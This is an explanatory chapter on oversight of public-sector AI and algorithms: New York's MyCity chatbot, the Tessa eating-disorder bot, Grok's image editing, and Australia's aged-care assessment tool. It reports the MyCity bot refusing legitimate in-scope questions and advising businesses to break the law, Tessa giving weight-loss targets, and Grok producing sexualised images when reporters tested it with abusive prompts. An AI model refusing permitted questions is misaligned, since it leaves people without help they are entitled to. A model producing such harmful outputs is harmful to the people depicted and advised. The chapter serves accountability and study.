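Setting a filter involves the same trade-off as setting the benefits office's threshold. A loose filter lets harmful answers through, and a strict one refuses legitimate questions. Few questions should be refused, so even with a fairly accurate filter, most of the blocked questions may be legitimate. To measure both error rates, testers need questions the bot should refuse and questions it should answer.

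### New York's MyCity chatbot

Mayor Eric Adams announced New York's chatbot in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's online services. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and a press release promised business owners trusted information from more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. The chatbot therefore had one job and an approved set of documents. It carried a note that it might produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content".

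The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (29 March 2024) reported how New York City's chatbot answered ordinary questions. The bot wrongly told users that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Quartz pointed out that the city had outlawed discrimination based on lawful source of income in 2008, with some exceptions. The bot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

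The following week, Offenhartz reported more of the bot's answers for the Associated Press. The bot wrongly suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, not disclosing a pregnancy, or refusing to cut their dreadlocks. It got two of the city's main waste rules wrong. It also said a restaurant could still serve cheese that a rodent had nibbled, after assessing the damage and informing the customers. A filter for offensive language would not have blocked any of these replies.

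Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the bot online. He said his team would fix the problems and that people develop technology by letting users find faults. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the bot to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that began with many errors and improved. The comparison is weak, because a driver usually notices a wrong turn within minutes, whereas an employer who wrongly keeps her workers' tips may not learn of the mistake until one of them sues. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a centre for responsible AI at New York University, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible".

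The city's first visible change was to the warnings. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* reports that, within days of the investigation, the city had labeled the bot "a beta product" on its web page and told visitors not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. The reporters then asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it answered that they could. Evidently nobody had made the bot's answers agree with the warning. Later the city improved some answers and, it seems, narrowed the range of questions the bot would answer. In March 2025 it widened the bot's scope again by adding material from 311, the city's general information service.

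The best evidence on how the bot performed after these changes is the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), dated 30 December, which gives the launch date as September 2023 rather than October. Staff at the technology office, which ran the bot, had reviewed 48 questions that it should have answered. It had failed to answer 23 of them, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. When asked about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance, it replied that its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics, even though all three are such topics. The 48 questions may not have been typical, so the bot probably didn't refuse half of all the questions people asked.

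The Comptroller's auditors also ran their own tests. When they asked how far from the property line a restaurant could put out its trash, the chatbot refused to answer, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question word for word. Swapping the order of a few words in a question about summer camps turned an uninformative reply into a useful one, and writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also affected the response. The auditors worried that these inconsistencies would most affect people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

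The technology office replied that the bot was more than 95 per cent accurate and that about 2.25 per cent of responses received negative feedback. The auditors answered that the office had left some questions out of its accuracy calculation, and that with every question counted, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8 to 92.7 per cent. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. Dividing 50 by all the questions gives roughly the office's figure, but counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. Dividing by 70 gives the auditors' 71 per cent, which probably overstates dissatisfaction, since annoyed people are more likely to leave a rating. Neither percentage is a good measure of harmful answers, because users who don't realize an answer is wrong, such as a restaurant owner wrongly told she can keep the tips, have no reason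 to rate it badly.

By then Zohran Mamdani was about to replace Adams as mayor. A member of his transition team had seen the press coverage and suggested cutting the bot as a possible saving, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*. At a press conference on a $12 billion budget gap, Mamdani called the bot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February 2026, 22 months after the first investigation, the city had taken it down, with a notice that the beta test had ended.

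It is hard to say how much the added limits achieved, because nobody published a count of harmful answers before and after the changes. The city corrected some of the bot's answers. The auditors retried questions from the press reports but didn't report how many the bot now answered correctly. The bot's refusals of proper questions are better documented, and they made it less useful for its job.

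The limits may also have helped keep the bot online. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms and found that many owners tried to repair a system before they abandoned it. In New York, officials could cite each repair when critics called the bot unsafe. The beta label was especially useful because it let officials excuse errors without committing the city to a date for fixing them, and they told the auditors that they had no plans to move the bot out of beta. But Adams had said he wouldn't "run away" from the technology, so he might well have kept the bot without any new disclaimers. The change of mayor and the budget gap are the more obvious reasons for its removal.

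### Tessa

Researchers built Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit. At first they set a much tighter limit by writing every reply in advance, because they didn't think AI was ready for these users. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, says the bot "couldn't go off the rails" by design.

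In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa for NEDA free of charge, upgraded its systems and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Tessa could now produce replies that no one had written or reviewed. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, says the change was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says Cass never told NEDA about it and NEDA would not have approved it. In a statement to Cheddar, NEDA said the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Neither side describes any test of the upgraded bot on the people it was meant for.

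In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It soon gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. Such advice could worsen the illness of Tessa's users, but a general-purpose filter would have been unlikely to block it because most dieters could read it without harm.

NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots. Johnson and colleagues recount that NEDA's head of communications had first accused a critic on Instagram of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it. NEDA was under unusual pressure because, less than a week earlier, it had announced plans to replace its human helpline staff with the bot (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). It also had less to lose than New York, since it paid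 Cass nothing to run Tessa.

The response looks slower when measured from the earlier complaints. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders charity, sent in screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. That wording soon disappeared. Rauws says it came from the prewritten script, which Fitzsimmons-Craft denies. He also says that the generative feature produced another reply outside NEDA's guidelines in early 2023 and that Cass dealt with that too, although Thompson says she doesn't know which incident he means. Fixing single replies works for a script, because a deleted sentence can't come back. But a model that composes its own replies can give the same bad advice in different words, and the fault Maxwell found was of this kind.

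When Tessa went offline, NEDA was also closing its helpline, which had run for more than 20 years. This left it with no chatbot or person to answer messages, though it still offered a screening tool and a map of resources.

### Grok's image editing

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, can do many things, but its image-editing function did one job. A user on X, Musk's social network, supplied a photo and an instruction, and Grok returned an altered photo. In late 2025 people began using it to undress strangers in photos. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images that sexualised children at 23,000 or more. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites an analysis that found up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in late December. Grok's existing limit usually blocked nudity but allowed a closely related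 kind of abusive image, in which the person was shown in revealing clothes.

X first restricted image editing to paying users. Fewer people could then make such pictures, but those who paid could still make the same kinds. A European Commission spokesman said the restriction changed nothing. X then blocked all edits worldwide that showed real people in revealing clothing, and blocked newly generated images of that sort where they are illegal.

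Desmarais's *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports that a think tank examined what users were making with Grok in mid-January 2026 and found that the overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity. That finding alone doesn't show that the block had failed, because the block doesn't cover explicit pictures of invented people. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which nine reporters gave Grok prompts that described abuse, often stating that the person in the photo had not consented. According to the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and in 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had explicitly warned that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later, Grok produced them for 29 of 43 prompts.

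The failure rate fell from 82 to 67 per cent between the two rounds, but the drop could be chance because there were so few prompts. The comparison with other companies is more informative, because systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the identical prompts, so a working limit was possible at the time. Reuters tested for harmful images, and its counts don't show how often any of these systems refuses an innocent request, such as changing the colour of a coat.

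Complaints continued after the winter. In June, IBTimes UK published *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), although hosting such images does not show that Grok was still producing new ones. In September, Robins-Early's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (2026) reported a survivor's allegation that Grok had used photos of her to generate new illegal images. Musk denied knowing that Grok had ever produced naked images of minors. By October, xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had stopped UK users of the separate Grok app from viewing, generating or sharing pornography, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

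The main British and European inquiries are still open in December 2026. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began its investigation of X on 12 January, a week after first contacting the company. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue, which include updating the risk assessment before any significant change to the service. Ofcom can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On 14 October Ofcom announced that it would now decide, on the evidence it had gathered, whether X had complied. If it has reasonable grounds to think that X hasn't, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision. The investigation has already led X to change its service, after Ofcom found that unverified accounts could still reach some pornography there.

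The European Commission opened its own inquiry in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. SigmaLive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA* reports that the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, and whether it submitted a special risk report before introducing them. Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports X has produced under the Act and found that none mentions or assesses Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or closely related to it. That seems right for a function people used within X, but the Commission hasn't ruled on it. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December, but Vergnolle doubts that a new rule will help much if regulators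 don't enforce existing ones.

### Testing again after every change

People write a limit with particular failures in mind, and it can stop working when something around it changes. Tessa's script was safe as long as the chatbot could only follow it. Grok's limit on nudity did not cover revealing clothes, and that gap mattered far more once anyone on X could edit a stranger's photo. New York's bot turned away questions about services that the city had added to its scope a few months earlier. A supplier's update to the general-purpose model behind a chatbot can have similar effects, even if the deployer changes nothing.

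The remedy is to repeat the tests after every change to the model, the documents or how the bot is used. An owner can keep a set of questions, including some the bot should refuse, with an agreed response to each, and run them all before the changed version goes live. Each question needs to be asked several times in different wordings, because New York's bot could fail a question once and answer it a moment later. When the NYC Comptroller recommended such structured testing, the technology office replied that it already did this. Its evidence was a one-page summary of a 2023 test that predated the city's corrections and the 311 material.

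Like the limit, a fixed set of questions covers only the failures that somebody has thought of. The owner, like the benefits office, also needs to check a fairly large random sample, in this case of answers to real questions. If a bot answers 100 random questions correctly, its true error rate could still be about 3 per cent, because a bot that bad would pass such a test roughly one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, around 66 of the answers to the 2,200 questions that New Yorkers asked in July and August 2025 would be wrong. Ruling out an error rate of 0.3 per cent with the same confidence takes about 1,000 correct answers in a row.

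## Human reviewers and the power to override

Filters and tests miss some wrong outputs, and organisations often respond, as the DWP did, that a person makes the final decision. How much this helps depends on what that person can see and do, and the phrase "a human in the loop" is used for very different jobs.

### Deciding, approving and stepping in

Sometimes a person decides and the system only advises. A child protection worker, for example, takes a call about a family, reads the records, looks at a risk score and chooses whether to send an investigator. In other cases the system makes the decision but a person must approve it. A benefits office could require a caseworker to sign off every suspended payment, for instance. A system can also act alone while a person watches and can step in, like the safety driver in a self-driving test car.

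These jobs differ most when the person is tired or busy. A child protection worker who ignores the score still has to decide for herself. A caseworker with a full queue can approve a file with one click, and a safety driver who looks away lets the car keep driving. Each therefore needs slightly different things to do the job properly.

| What the reviewer needs | To decide with advice | To approve | To step in |
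|---|---|---|---|
| Information beyond the score | The whole file, preferably read before the score | The facts behind this output, and what weighed most | A live view, with a warning when a case is unusual |
| Time | Enough to reach her own view | A quota she can meet while rejecting some outputs | Enough notice to act before the harm happens |
| Training | The task itself, and the tool's known errors | Practice on files with planted errors | Regular practice at doing the task by hand |
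| Authority | To depart from the advice | To reject the output and substitute another | To stop the system |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Managers don't count departures against her | Rejecting takes no more paperwork than approving | A false alarm costs her nothing |

A gap in one row can make the others useless. Giving a reviewer three hours with a file doesn't help if the reviewer isn't allowed to change the result. The Australian government imposed roughly this restriction on thousands of older people's assessments.

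### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Since 1 November 2025, older Australians who want government-funded help at home have had to be assessed with the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. An assessor visits or phones, asks about health, mobility and daily life, and records the answers. The questionnaire includes 11 clinically validated tests, which the assessor uses where they apply. An algorithm, which the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes as rules-based, then assigns a funding level. The eight levels are worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, and an error of one level can change a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long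 they wait.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers that the department released under freedom of information law, describe three layers in the funding calculation. The algorithm considers what the person can do for herself, then how well her existing help meets her needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and support. Assessors can also write free-text notes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, then issues the classification.

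The department based the algorithm on 22,002 assessments from a trial that began in April 2023. It asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether this data was good enough. Taylor Fry mainly considered a classification system that would work alongside human funding assessments, and thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before it directly affected anyone's funding. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, so it can't justify doing so.

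There is also doubt about what the algorithm learned to predict. Experts estimated from the answers how much support someone would need, and no public evidence shows how closely those estimates match the care people turn out to need. The Hindustan Times article explains that designers would ideally check instead whether people did well on the amount of care they received.

Assessors could override the tool in a small 2022 trial, in which actors played the older people. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department, in early guidance, promised them the same power after the launch. The government withdrew it for ongoing home support before the tool went live. Under the manual that took effect on 1 November, assessors had to accept the level of ongoing home support the algorithm assigned, and could depart from it only to recommend residential care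 or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care.

The override button stayed in the software for the permitted cases, with a prompt for a reason each time. The department planned to monitor how assessors used it and to raise any use outside the guidance with their employers as part of contract management. It promised to be "supportive and educational" while everyone adjusted. Even so, an assessor who thought a result was wrong now knew that the department, which paid her employer, would be counting overrides.

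Officials gave their reasons at a Senate hearing covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Greg Pugh, a senior official, said that under the old system people with similar clinical needs received very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved roughly 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages at the highest of the old levels, but as many as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. He also cited A$4 billion in unspent package money as evidence that some people had received more than they needed.

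Inconsistency between assessors is a fault, and someone placed two levels too low by a strict assessor has as good a complaint as someone placed there by an algorithm. But the approval rates don't show which assessors were wrong, and some of the difference may reflect older or sicker populations. Removing discretion from the last step also leaves the earlier steps open to judgement. Two assessors can still record the same kitchen or bad knee differently, and about 24 per cent of assessments are done by phone. An assessor who disagrees with a result may now be tempted to change her answers until the level looks right, which is harder for the department to detect than an override with a written reason.

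Senator David Pocock asked what assessors were for if they couldn't override the tool. Julia Atkinson, another official, said that the delegate checked that the assessor had filled in the tool properly, and that the human decision was "to run the algorithm" and confirm that the information was accurate. The delegate therefore has authority over the inputs but not the output. The officials couldn't say how often delegates had challenged a result.

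### Complaints, reviews and the Senate

By February 2026 the complaints had reached Parliament. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Monique Ryan, an independent MP, asked the minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "robo aged care", an allusion to Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts. Later that month the government's National Aged Care Advisory Council asked for clearer communication so that older people would understand how decisions were made and "have confidence in the human oversight of the system" (*Meeting Communique*, 2026). That communication would have had to explain that the human could not change the result.

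A person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days to ask the department to review it. At the time of the Senate hearing, the department had registered around 800 requests and finalised 181, of which 24 led to a different decision. Liao gives a later count of 989 requests since the November launch, compared with 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year under the old system. By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989. It changed the decision in 132 cases and affirmed it in 92. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Liao gives no outcome for the remaining 65.

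The department changed 22 per cent of the decisions in the requests it finalised, or 59 per cent counting only those it either affirmed or changed. The second figure better shows how often the department changes a contested decision once somebody considers it. Neither figure is the algorithm's error rate, because people who received too much, like the households whose overpayments the benefits office missed, rarely ask for a review. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and at that pace fewer than one person in 100 asked for a review. Many others may have accepted a wrong result because they were ill or because nobody had explained what produced it.

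The government then made several exceptions. On 3 June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently they needed help. It also introduced a temporary workaround involving double assessments, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. In July it added an escalation pathway, which lets assessors refer complex cases to the department when the funding doesn't seem to match the person's needs. Liao explains that assessors can change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still determines the final funding. Craig Gear, who runs the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called the move sensible but said the appeals process still needed clarifying.

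Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, argued that the exceptions amounted to admitting that the tool didn't work. Her bill would let a qualified assessor vary a result that underestimated someone's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the assessor had used the tool, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could seek a new assessment. The Senate passed the bill with votes from the Coalition, the Greens, One Nation and Pocock, while Labor voted against it, according to the Nationals' press release *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*. On 19 August senators went further and backed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool, according to People with Disability Australia's *PWDA welcomes Senate rejection of automated aged care assessments*. Neither vote changed the law, because the motion wasn't binding and the bill also needed to pass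 the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

The bill's override would mostly raise estimates. That suits the people who are complaining, and it means a mistaken override would waste only public money. But it wouldn't correct overestimates, and if some assessors used it much more readily than others, the old differences between regions could return. Comparing assessors' override rates would be a fairly easy way to watch for this.

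### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a 104-page report on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anderson found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and that assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate. He wrote that the department may still not "understand key components of the legal framework it created", in a passage quoted by Orange City Life.

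Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describes one of the complaints he received, about a mother with a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs who faced a wait of ten to eleven months for help. Her needs could change a good deal in that time.

Anderson called the tool a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, in October 2025, an official had written in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box. The official meant that the algorithm used ordinary rules and equations that a specialist could follow. But the same email noted that the published rules left out the equations for the compounding factors, which outsiders would need to check the whole algorithm. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, and Anderson said it wasn't yet clear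 whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

The department said it had tested the system thoroughly, citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and the 200,000 assessments of 2024–25. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. A trial in which people can still override the output provides little evidence of what happens once they can't. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, a summary of the Guardian's coverage, adds that the department hadn't verified whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. This weakens the case for relying on either the assessors or the algorithm, whose output depends on what the assessors enter.

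Anderson didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. But providers earn more when clients receive more funding, and nobody knows how many outcomes were correct. Anderson's findings are much stronger on who has authority and who can see the rules than on the tool's accuracy.

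One of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its escalation process. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. In November a Senate committee also recommended letting a person intervene at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. A later review can reach the same answer as a person intervening at assessment, but the older person has to notice the error, ask for the review and manage in the meantime.

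### How often reviewers miss errors

Giving assessors the power to override results would reduce errors only if they could tell which results are wrong. Research on whether human reviewers can do this is mostly discouraging. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argued that all of them assume people can catch bad outputs, an ability people have not shown in experiments or in practice.

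The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, mentions it by name. Experience offers only partial protection. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 per cent and 46 per cent.

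Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 AI-trained doctors six written cases with diagnostic advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors whose advice was sound. The trial was small. The error rate was also far higher than a decent tool's would be, though that should have made the doctors more suspicious, since frequent errors are easier to notice than rare ones.

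Discrimination is especially hard to catch when reviewing one case at a time. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a system designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports that participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Their decisions showed less gender bias with the fair system, although their own biases still had an effect. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

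For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with a neutral system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated system favoured one group, they followed its preference up to 90 per cent of the time.

Reviewers in a real office sometimes do much better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a risk score from 1 to 20 for the family. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong, and nobody had told the staff. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Because the errors happened by accident during ordinary work, this is better evidence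 about real offices than an experiment with invented files.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022), a later study of the same tool, compared the staff's decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation would have been 20 percentage points under the algorithm alone, but was 9 points under the staff's decisions. Workers told the researchers that they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the score left out. The smaller gap doesn't prove that more decisions were right, but it shows that reviewers can reduce a disparity in a tool's recommendations.

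The Allegheny staff had heard the call and could read the family's records, so they knew things the score didn't reflect. Most participants in the experiments had little more than the material in front of them and a confident suggestion. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and reached a compatible result. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

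Australian assessors look more like the Allegheny staff than like the people in the experiments. They meet or speak to the person they are assessing, for up to three hours in complex cases, and write notes that the algorithm never uses. So they might plausibly catch some of its errors, but this is a guess until somebody compares their judgement with the algorithm's on the same clients.

### When review adds errors

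Reviewers also overturn correct outputs, and can introduce more errors than they fix. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. Reviewers read them all, correct 30 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturn 2 per cent of the right ones. They fix 150 errors but introduce 190, which leaves 540 wrong outputs.

| | Outputs | Changed by reviewers | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
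| Wrong before review | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| Right before review | 9,500 | 190 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 340 | 540 |

The reviewers have added 40 errors, although they were right about 98 per cent of the correct outputs. As with the benefits office's letters, the cause is that sound cases far outnumber faulty ones. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *o* the share of right outputs that they overturn, review reduces errors only when

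*c* / *o* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

With 5 per cent of outputs wrong, the right-hand side is 19, so reviewers must be 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one to break even. These reviewers are only 15 times as likely (30 divided by 2). To break even, they would have to correct 38 per cent of the wrong outputs or overturn fewer than 1.6 per cent of the right ones. The required ratio rises as the tool improves. If only 1 per cent of its outputs were wrong, the ratio would be 99.

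Extra information and training can raise *c*. Requiring a written reason may lower *o* by discouraging hunches, though it can also discourage justified overrides. Changing which outputs the reviewers read may be easier. Suppose the office can pick out 1,000 unusual outputs that contain 300 of the 500 errors. If equally skilled reviewers read only those, they would correct 90 errors and add 14, leaving 424 errors in total. They would also have ten times as long for each file. The other 200 errors would go unread, so the office would still need random checks to learn what they were.

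Counting errors equally can mislead because some do more harm than others. If the 150 corrections restored rent payments and the 190 new mistakes were short delays, the review would be worth having despite the higher total. It would be worse than the total suggests if the new mistakes were the ones that stopped rent payments. An office can't tell which is the case from its override rate alone. It needs someone independent to judge a sample of the outputs reviewers changed and a sample of those they left alone.

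### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who can't prevent errors may still be useful to the institution as someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human closest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

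One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was letting out coolant, but the indicator light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the valve was shut and made the situation worse. Much of the early blame fell on them, even though the plant's designers had given them a misleading light.

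Green also argues that requiring human review can make a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable, because officials can say that a person is in charge. This draws attention away from whether the agency should be using the algorithm at all. He wants agencies to provide evidence that the oversight works, and also to justify the algorithm itself and win public approval before they adopt it.

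Most of the public criticism has fallen on the department, the minister and the algorithm rather than the Australian delegate, although she seems well placed to become a crumple zone because she makes the decision in law but has no power to make a different one. This is probably because officials admitted to senators that delegates couldn't override the algorithm, and assessors had already complained about losing that power. A nominal reviewer shields an institution best when nobody outside knows how little she can do. If the benefits office told claimants that "a caseworker reviews every decision" and never mentioned the ninety seconds, it could keep up the appearance for years.

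### Reasons to keep an override anyway

Elish and Green give good reasons to distrust a reviewer whose role is mostly nominal. That doesn't mean an organisation should remove the reviewer's power to change a result, even where overrides don't improve average accuracy.

A tool's average accuracy reveals little about unusual cases, where a person is most likely to know something the designers didn't foresee. Motor neurone disease is rare, so the 22,002 trial assessments probably included few people who had it. Correcting all of those cases would hardly change the tool's overall accuracy, but because the disease can progress quickly, it could determine whether someone gets help while they can still use it. The government eventually created a special pathway for the disease. Other conditions that progress as fast will need their own exceptions, and the government will add each one only after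 someone has suffered from the gap. An assessor with the power to override the tool could make the exception during the assessment.

People also have a claim to reasons from someone who could have decided otherwise. A delegate who must accept the algorithm's result can explain which answers it used, but she can't say why that level of care is right for this woman, because she never had to consider it. If she can override the result, she has to defend a decision to leave it alone. Social Mag compares the Australian case with the position of France's Défenseur des droits, a public rights watchdog. The watchdog holds that human control should be concrete and meaningful, and that people need to understand a decision to contest it.

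An appeal is easier to bring when a qualified person has already written down why the result looks wrong. Otherwise, the claimant has to make the case herself within 28 days, often without knowing which answers lowered her level. The argument for an override is weaker when appeals are quick and a wrong output does little damage in the meantime, as with a tool that sorts the post.

An unrestricted override would bring back some of the inconsistency between assessors that worries the department. To limit this, the department could require a written reason for each override, have a second assessor check a random sample, and publish how override rates vary between regions. Much of this was already feasible in November 2025, when the software asked assessors for a reason every time they used the override button. The department planned to monitor those overrides to discourage the ones outside its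 guidance. It could also have sorted the same records by diagnosis to find where the algorithm was going wrong.

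## How journalists investigate a system, and what follows

Senators' questioning of officials, internal papers released by the department, and assessors' complaints to specialist news sites revealed how little Australia's aged care assessors could change. Most systems never get a parliamentary hearing, and reporters often have to work out for themselves what a system does. In a 2014 report for Columbia University, Nicholas Diakopoulos, a scholar of computing and journalism, called this work "algorithmic accountability reporting". He explained how reporters could infer some of a program's rules without seeing the code, by comparing its inputs with its outputs. One of his examples was a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of the office supplier Staples. Reporters loaded the company's website as if from different postcodes and found that it tended to offer lower prices to people who lived near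 a rival's shop.

### From a tip to a published analysis

Suppose the hospital cleaner takes her letter to a local reporter. The letter doesn't mention a score, so the reporter first has to find out that a program exists. Tender notices, contracts, budgets and audit reports often name a system years before anybody complains about it.

She then asks the office for records. The office can easily refuse a request for everything about the algorithm, so she does better to ask separately for the staff manual, the list of inputs, the vendor's contract, any tests for accuracy or bias, and the number of people flagged each month. If the office refuses, another body may hold copies. The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports used the courts as well as freedom of information laws to get technical details for its 2023 investigation of European welfare systems.

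People who work with the program can tell her what the documents leave out, such as whether caseworkers really read the files. These sources can also be mistaken or have a grudge, so she needs records that confirm what they say.

What a journalist can prove about a program that flags benefit claims depends on whether she gets its code or its outcome data. With working code, she can change one detail of an invented claim and see how the score changes, but she can't tell whether the people the program flagged had actually been overpaid. Outcome data records whom the program flagged and what investigators then found, so she can use it to calculate error rates but not explain them. Lighthouse Reports obtained working models but no outcome data in the Netherlands and France. In Sweden, it obtained outcome data but not the model.

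A reporter who gets neither can sometimes test the system from outside, as The Markup did when it asked New York's chatbot questions. The best tests use pairs of inputs that differ in only one way, so that any consistent difference in the results comes from that difference. Testing from outside works for chatbots and shopping sites, but it would be a bad way to investigate the benefits office, because submitting a made-up claim is fraud.

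To compare groups, the reporter also needs cases that the program did not flag. With only flagged cases, she can work out what share of the flags were wrong, but not how likely an honest shift worker was to get a letter. A random sample of all claims is ideal, provided somebody has checked every claim in it.

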